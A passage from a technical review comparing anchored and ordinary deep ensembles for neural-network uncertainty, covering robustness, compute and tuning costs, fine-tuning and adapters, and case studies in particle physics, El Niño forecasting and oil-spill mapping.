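Izmailov and colleagues explain that deep ensembles avoid the problem because their members are MAP estimates, which set the unused weights to zero. This works only when the penalty is centred on zero. A fully trained anchored member is also a MAP estimate, but for a prior centred on its anchor, and Pearce and colleagues prove that its unused weights end at random draws from the original prior. Anchored ensembles therefore give the weights on an always-black pixel random values from the prior, as nearly exact Bayesian networks do.

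The random weights are also similar in size. The rule that Pearce and colleagues used for regression priors gives the input weights a standard deviation of 0.11 when the bias variance is 10 and the input has 784 pixels. This is almost the same as the 0.1 in the MNIST experiments of Izmailov and colleagues.

Anchored ensembles differ from the exact posterior in two ways that could make them more robust. In directions where the data vary little, their weights vary less than they would under the exact posterior. And if training stops early, unused weights may still be near their small starting values. Both differences are side effects of an inexact method, so they are poor reasons to rely on it.

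An experiment without anchors supports the worry. Izmailov and colleagues trained single networks on MNIST with no penalty, drawing the starting weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, with $b$ from 0.001 to 1. Unused weights keep their starting values, so a large $b$ leaves them large and random, much as an anchor would. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. Networks with small starting weights and no penalty were about as robust as those with weight decay, though weight decay helped against some corruptions, including Gaussian noise. A large $b$ can also make training harder, so the unused weights may not explain the whole effect.

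The closest to a direct test on images is Delaunoy and Louppe's experiment, in which 80% of the test set was corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The anchored ensemble and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed on 74.6% of predictions, which shows only that their accuracies differ by at most 25.4 points. The experiment did not include an ordinary deep ensemble, so it does not show whether anchored or ordinary ensembles handle corrupted images better.

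In regression, one direct comparison favours anchoring. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) predicted the behaviour of materials from as few as 50 training points. When the test inputs came from a different range, the ordinary ensemble understated its uncertainty, while the anchored ensemble had lower errors and its uncertainty estimates were about as good as on familiar inputs. However, the anchored ensemble's prior encoded knowledge about the function, so the random part of each member was plausible in the new range. In Lorsung's tests, which used no such knowledge, the ordinary ensemble usually had lower errors both inside and outside the gaps in the data.

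These results suggest that the value of the randomness depends on what information the prior contains about the unused directions. An anchor drawn independently for every pixel contains no information about images, and it can help the ensemble recognise that a picture is strange but make it worse at classifying that picture. Drawing the anchors from EmpCov, and using the same covariance in the penalty, would remove most of the harm from noise in the always-black pixels, but probably also much of the extra caution on noise images in the Fashion MNIST experiment. To test this trade-off, a study could train the three ensembles with the same architecture and schedule, then report both accuracy on corrupted images and AUROC on unseen classes. The Fashion MNIST experiment could have measured accuracy on altered images, since rotated, flipped and inverted clothes keep their labels, but Pearce and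 colleagues report only the ensembles' confidence on them.

It is unclear how well either method resists inputs that an attacker optimises to fool the network. The images that Pearce and colleagues label adversarial are rotated, flipped, inverted or noisy, and the original deep ensemble recipe uses adversarial examples in training to smooth its predictions. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proof by Carbone and others that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks in the limit of very large networks and abundant data, but an ensemble of five networks is far from that limit.

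## Cost, tuning and use in practice

An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times the training time, storage and prediction time of a single network, with or without anchors. Anchoring adds very little computation, but it requires choosing a prior variance for each layer and, in regression, estimating the noise.

### Compute and memory

The network of 8.7 million weights that Pearce and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 takes up 35 MB at 32-bit precision, so five of them take up 174 MB. Training with Adam already keeps four numbers per weight in memory (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), and the anchor adds a fifth. Computing the penalty takes a few operations per weight at each step, regardless of batch size. The anchors can be discarded after training, so an anchored ensemble then needs the same storage and compute as a deep ensemble of the same size.

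Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, measured prediction time for a simulated fleet of four unmanned boats that map an oil spill and replan their routes after every step. Evidential deep learning, which gets its uncertainty from a single pass through one network, took 3.9 milliseconds per step. Prediction took about 4 times as long with a deep ensemble of five networks, 35 times as long with Monte Carlo dropout using 30 passes, and 700 times as long with a Gaussian process refitted at every step.

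Tuning multiplies the compute again. Casado-Pérez and colleagues allowed every neural method 50 trial settings, and put the compute at 1.9 GPU-hours for the ensemble and 0.4 to 0.7 for the others, because each ensemble trial trains all five members. Tuning one network and reusing its settings for every member takes less compute. This mostly works for a deep ensemble, as long as one fits a temperature after averaging. It works less well for an anchored ensemble, because the prior mainly affects how much the members disagree, which cannot be measured from a single network.

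Ready-made software also favours deep ensembles. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, compare the methods available in six uncertainty libraries. Two of the six include deep ensembles, and the comparison has no entry for anchored ones. Writing the penalty by hand takes a few lines of code, but it is easy to leave the optimiser's ordinary weight decay switched on by mistake. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and an anchor penalty of strength $\gamma$, the two combine into

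$$\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert w-a\rVert^2 = (\lambda+\gamma)\,\Big\lVert w - \tfrac{\gamma}{\lambda+\gamma}\,a\Big\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

If weight decay is as strong as the anchoring penalty, each anchor effectively moves halfway to zero. Unused weights then have a quarter of the intended variance, and the ensemble loses much of the disagreement that anchoring is meant to provide.

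### Tuning the prior with a Gaussian process

Pearce and colleagues avoided most of the network training that tuning would require by choosing the prior and the noise on the matching Gaussian process. With ten candidate values for each, a grid search over five-member ensembles would train 500 networks, whereas the Gaussian process needs only 100 fits and no network training. They judged each candidate pair by the likelihood of the training part and the NLL of the validation part. They used real networks only for a random search over the remaining training settings. The chosen variance for the hidden biases ranged from 2 on the Song data to 200 on Naval, so there is no safe default value.

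The procedure has three limits, and data size is the most obvious. An exact Gaussian process stores one number for every pair of training points, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of points.

| Training points | Memory for the matrix | Time, relative to 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the reduced set) | 32 MB | 1 |
| 36,600 (80% of Protein) | 11 GB | 6,000 |
| 412,000 (80% of Song) | 1.4 TB | 9 million |

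Cutting the data to 2,000 points avoids this problem, since the prior should not depend on the amount of data, but it makes the estimates noisier.

The method also needs a kernel for the architecture. Simple kernels exist for networks with one hidden layer and common activation functions. For their two-layer networks, Pearce and colleagues reused the one-layer priors, divided the learning rate by 4 and trained for 1.5 times as many epochs. This improved the NLL on Energy from 0.96 to 0.61 but made it slightly worse on Naval. The matching Gaussian process is a poor approximation of a deep network whose features change a lot during training.

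The last limit is classification, where the Gaussian process has no simple closed form. Pearce and colleagues list the optimiser, learning rate and batch size for their image and text classifiers, but no prior variances, so other researchers can't reproduce those priors from the description. A workable substitute is to draw untrained networks from the prior and check whether their predictions look plausible, as Sengupta and colleagues did with their climate models.

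The anchored ensemble may be unnecessary where the tuning procedure works best. The Gaussian process that Pearce and colleagues used for tuning had a better NLL than the five-member anchored ensemble on eight of the ten UCI data sets, although often by a small margin. Someone with a few thousand examples can use the Gaussian process itself. The ensemble becomes attractive when there is too much data for a Gaussian process but the network is still simple enough to have a meaningful prior.

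### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Most people who use a large network fine-tune a pretrained one, and ensemble members fine-tuned from the same network differ less than members trained from scratch.

Standard anchoring causes a different problem in fine-tuning, where it makes the network slowly lose what it learned before. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object, and someone fine-tunes it on photographs of ten bird species. The weights that detect wheels now hardly affect the fit, so a standard anchor would pull them towards random values. Ordinary weight decay would cause a similar loss by shrinking them towards zero.

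The natural repair is to centre the prior on the pretrained weights $w_0$ and draw the anchor of member $j$ as

$$a_j = w_0 + s\,\epsilon_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is the prior standard deviation. The scale has to be small. A unit with 4,096 inputs of size about 1 receives a random change of standard deviation $s\sqrt{4096} = 64s$, which is 0.64 for $s = 0.01$, and every layer adds its own disturbance. Fine-tuning is also short, so unused weights that start at $w_0$ would probably not reach their anchors. Each member should therefore start at its anchor. Pearce and colleagues advise against this for networks trained from scratch, but here the anchors lie close to a network that already works. These choices follow from the algebra, and would still need a test against a plain fine-tuned ensemble.

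Using the pretrained weights as the anchor for every member does not have the same effect. *An Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Informed Neural Network Solution for the Black-Scholes Equation* (Kazemian, Farhani and Yazdi, 2025) describes its method as anchored ensembling. The method prices stock options by training a network to satisfy the equation that governs their price. It trains one network for about 50,000 epochs, then fine-tunes 30 copies for about 5,000 epochs each. All 30 copies start from the first network's weights and are anchored to them, and they differ only in their random seeds and training batches.

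Training one network and then fine-tuning 30 copies of it, each anchored at the first network's weights, takes 200,000 epochs instead of the 1.5 million needed for 30 full runs. But it removes the randomness that makes an anchored ensemble approximately Bayesian. In the one-weight model from the earlier sections, the first network would reach $w = 2$. Each copy would then minimise $(2-w)^2 + (w-2)^2$ and stay at 2, so the ensemble would have no spread. In a real network, the spread reflects how far 5,000 epochs of noisy training move the weights, so it depends on the learning rate and the length of the fine-tuning.

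The prices were accurate. On a European option with a strike price of $45, the RMSE was 7 cents and the ensemble's uncertainty was a few cents. For an American option, which the holder can exercise early, the RMSE was 9 cents, with errors of up to 30 cents near the strike price at expiry. Kazemian and colleagues call the uncertainty bands calibrated, but they leave measuring coverage and negative log-likelihood to future work, and the bands and errors could be similar in size by coincidence.

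### Adapters and last-layer ensembles

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the storage needed for fine-tuned models. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. An ensemble of five such corrections adds 2% to the storage of the pretrained model, but prediction still takes five passes through the model.

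In the usual set-up $B$ starts at zero, so every member initially computes the same function as the pretrained network. After fine-tuning, members still agree on any input where their outputs have not changed, even if the training data provide little information about that input. Ordinary weight decay on $A$ and $B$ preserves this agreement because it pulls the correction towards zero, and so the full weights towards $W_0$.

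Random anchors for $A$ and $B$ would break the agreement, but their scale is hard to choose. If the anchor values have standard deviation $s$, each entry of $BA$ has standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{8}$ at rank 8, so doubling $s$ quadruples the random correction.

A last-layer ensemble shares everything except the final layer. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified photographs of the seafloor with 100 final layers on top of one shared network, all trained together. In their example, the shared network has 100,000 parameters and each final layer has 1,000, so one pass through the shared network and all 100 final layers uses 200,000 parameters, while 100 passes through complete networks use about 10 million. They report nearly the same performance as deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks,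 with over 95% fewer parameters.

Gillis and colleagues relied on random starting weights to make the ensemble members differ and found them sufficient. They might not be sufficient with longer training or a weight penalty. If the shared features are fixed and the final layers have weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so fully trained final layers would all be identical.

Anchors suit an ensemble of final layers on a shared network because each final layer is a linear model of its features, which is where the theory of Pearce and colleagues fits best. In regression with fixed features, also adding noise to the targets would give exact posterior samples for that layer. The anchors are also tiny compared with the shared network. However, changes to the final layer can't correct the shared features. If the network gives a strange photograph the same features as a familiar one, every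 final layer will confidently make the same mistake.

### Anchors in a particle-physics fit

Mezrag, Sznajder and Wagner (2026), in *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon*, used anchors as Pearce and colleagues intended, with a separate random anchor for each member. In deeply virtual Compton scattering (DVCS), an electron strikes a proton or neutron and a high-energy photon comes out. The amplitudes of this process describe the target's internal structure. Experiments cover some conditions densely and others barely at all, and Mezrag and colleagues wanted wide error bands where data are missing. They rejected ordinary weight decay because it pulls every network's weights towards zero and makes those bands too narrow.

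The ensemble had 100 members, each fitted to its own copy of the data with random noise added according to the measurement errors. In a linear model, this noise supplies the variance that plain anchoring leaves out. One version used networks with ten hidden units and no physical assumptions, while the other used networks with five hidden units and built in known physical relations.

Mezrag and colleagues tuned their networks on artificial data from an existing physical model. They first set the number of hidden units without any penalty, then increased the penalty until the fit began to worsen. They chose a penalty strength of 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. This procedure protects the fit, but it can't show whether the spread of predictions is right where there are no data, because all sufficiently weak penalties fit about equally well.

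The meaning of the penalty strength also depends on the amount of data. Their loss averages the squared errors over $N$ data points and the squared distances from the anchor over $P$ parameters, so a strength $\lambda$ corresponds to a prior variance of

$$\sigma_p^2 = \frac{P}{\lambda N}.$$

The model without physical assumptions has roughly 970 parameters, and there are 12,822 proton measurements. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the implied prior standard deviation is about 2.8, close to the 2.5 used for the random starting weights. There are only 117 neutron measurements, so the same $\lambda$ would imply a standard deviation of about 29. If the neutron fit also used $\lambda = 0.01$, its penalty was around a hundred times too weak to imply the same prior as the proton fit.

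In this model, the average squared error per measurement, in units of the measurement variance, was 1.29 for protons and 0.76 for neutrons. A value below 1 could come from the weak penalty or from overstated measurement errors. The anchors were used to estimate uncertainty in regions without data, which neither figure tests.

### Forecasting El Niño as the climate changes

McAfee and Barnes could test uncertainty away from the training data because their climate simulations run to the end of the century. They forecast El Niño from three months of ocean temperature, ocean heat and wind. They trained one ensemble on simulated years from 1850 to 1949, another on years up to 2024 and a third on years up to 2098, then tested all three on separate simulations. All their members had ordinary weight decay, so these are zero-centred ensembles.

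The members' average NLL began to worsen in the early to mid-21st century, and their disagreement rose from about 2040. Both increases were larger for the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate. The shift was subtle because the researchers had subtracted the average warming from the inputs, leaving only changes in the pattern of variation.

A single network would have given little warning. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' own uncertainty fell slightly on average while their forecasts got worse. On photographs, by contrast, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added almost no information about a shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty already provided. The value of disagreement therefore depends on the task, and may be greatest where the outcome is noisy and the members' own uncertainty is already high.

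Disagreement between members was still a poor guide to the size of the error. It grew most for short forecasts, but NLL worsened more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. On ordinary test years, the ensembles were more accurate than their best member, but their NLL and Brier score were worse at leads of up to three months. The members were well calibrated, so averaging made the ensemble underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging corrected this.

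### When a system chooses its own observations

In the oil-spill study, a deep ensemble failed in a way that an ordinary test set would not reveal. Casado-Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 1,600 simulated spills, with random boat routes, to reconstruct a whole spill from the few points the boats had measured. On 400 held-out spills, also with random routes, the five-member deep ensemble had an RMSE of 0.084, which was better than Monte Carlo dropout (0.100) and the Gaussian process (0.118) but worse than evidential deep learning (0.036).

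In use, the boats went where the network was uncertain, which was usually on the spill, so 49% to 82% of their measurements fell there, compared with a median of 22% in training. With a planner that simulates many possible routes before each move, the ensemble's RMSE was 0.074 after a fifth of the travel budget. Further measurements raised it to 0.135 by the end, while the ensemble became more confident.

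The measurements themselves were good, since the evidential network had an RMSE of 0.020 when Casado-Pérez and colleagues gave it the same ones. They then placed the ensemble's measurement patterns on unrelated spills, where the points were no longer concentrated on the oil. This removed 27% to 45% of the ensemble's excess error over the evidential network, so this concentration explains a substantial part of the failure, but perhaps not most of it.

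All five members had learned from the same random routes, so they probably made similar errors on concentrated measurements, and disagreement can't reveal an error that every member shares. The ensemble still ranked locations fairly well by uncertainty, but the size of its predicted variance was even less accurate than on the random routes. The experiment did not include an anchored ensemble. Anchoring might have kept the disagreement from shrinking, but it would not have repaired the reconstruction.

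### Checks before choosing a method

For regression, the first step is to check the noise by training one network with a learned variance and comparing its validation NLL with the constant-variance limit for its RMSE, as in the earlier analysis of the UCI scores. If the NLL is clearly below that limit, the learned variance reflects which inputs are harder to predict, and the ensemble should keep it. An anchored ensemble can do so with the loss of Sengupta and colleagues. If the noise is close to zero, a constant variance is enough, but the anchored ensemble should have at least ten members because five sometimes agree by chance.

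The choice also depends on the size of the network and the data set. With a few thousand examples and a simple model, the Gaussian process is a good fit, at least as a reference. Full anchoring is best suited to a small network trained from scratch on more data. For a large pretrained network, trying anchors takes the least compute in a last-layer ensemble, and anyone using a plain ensemble of fine-tuned copies needs to check that its members disagree.

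The choice of ensemble also depends on whether a person can review uncertain predictions. If so, the costs of mistakes and reviews determine the confidence threshold. When a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should refer every case with a confidence below 95%, assuming calibrated confidence. Gillis and colleagues raise the threshold step by step and plot the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share that remains. With review available, the better ensemble is the one that leaves fewer errors for the same number of reviews, even if its raw accuracy is lower. If the system must answer every time, accuracy on shifted inputs matters more, and the random values that anchors give to unused weights may do harm.

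Answering both questions requires a shifted test set that resembles the expected use, such as data from a later year, another hospital or a different region. Torch-Uncertainty supplies 12 altered versions of standard image sets and six sets of unfamiliar images. These are convenient, but performance on artificially blurred images may be a poor guide to performance with a new camera. It's best to keep two shifted sets, one for choosing the method and one for reporting the result, and to fit the temperature on neither. If the system selects its own inputs, the test has to run the whole loop, as the oil-spill study did.

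The comparison should include a zero-centred ensemble as a control, with the same penalty strength, training schedule and number of members. Lafage and colleagues add that the best training epoch for one score is often not the best for another, so every method should use the same stopping rule. With three kinds of ensemble, five members each and three repeats, the comparison requires training 45 networks. If the kinds of ensemble differ less than repeats of the same kind do, the deep ensemble is preferable because it is easier to maintain.
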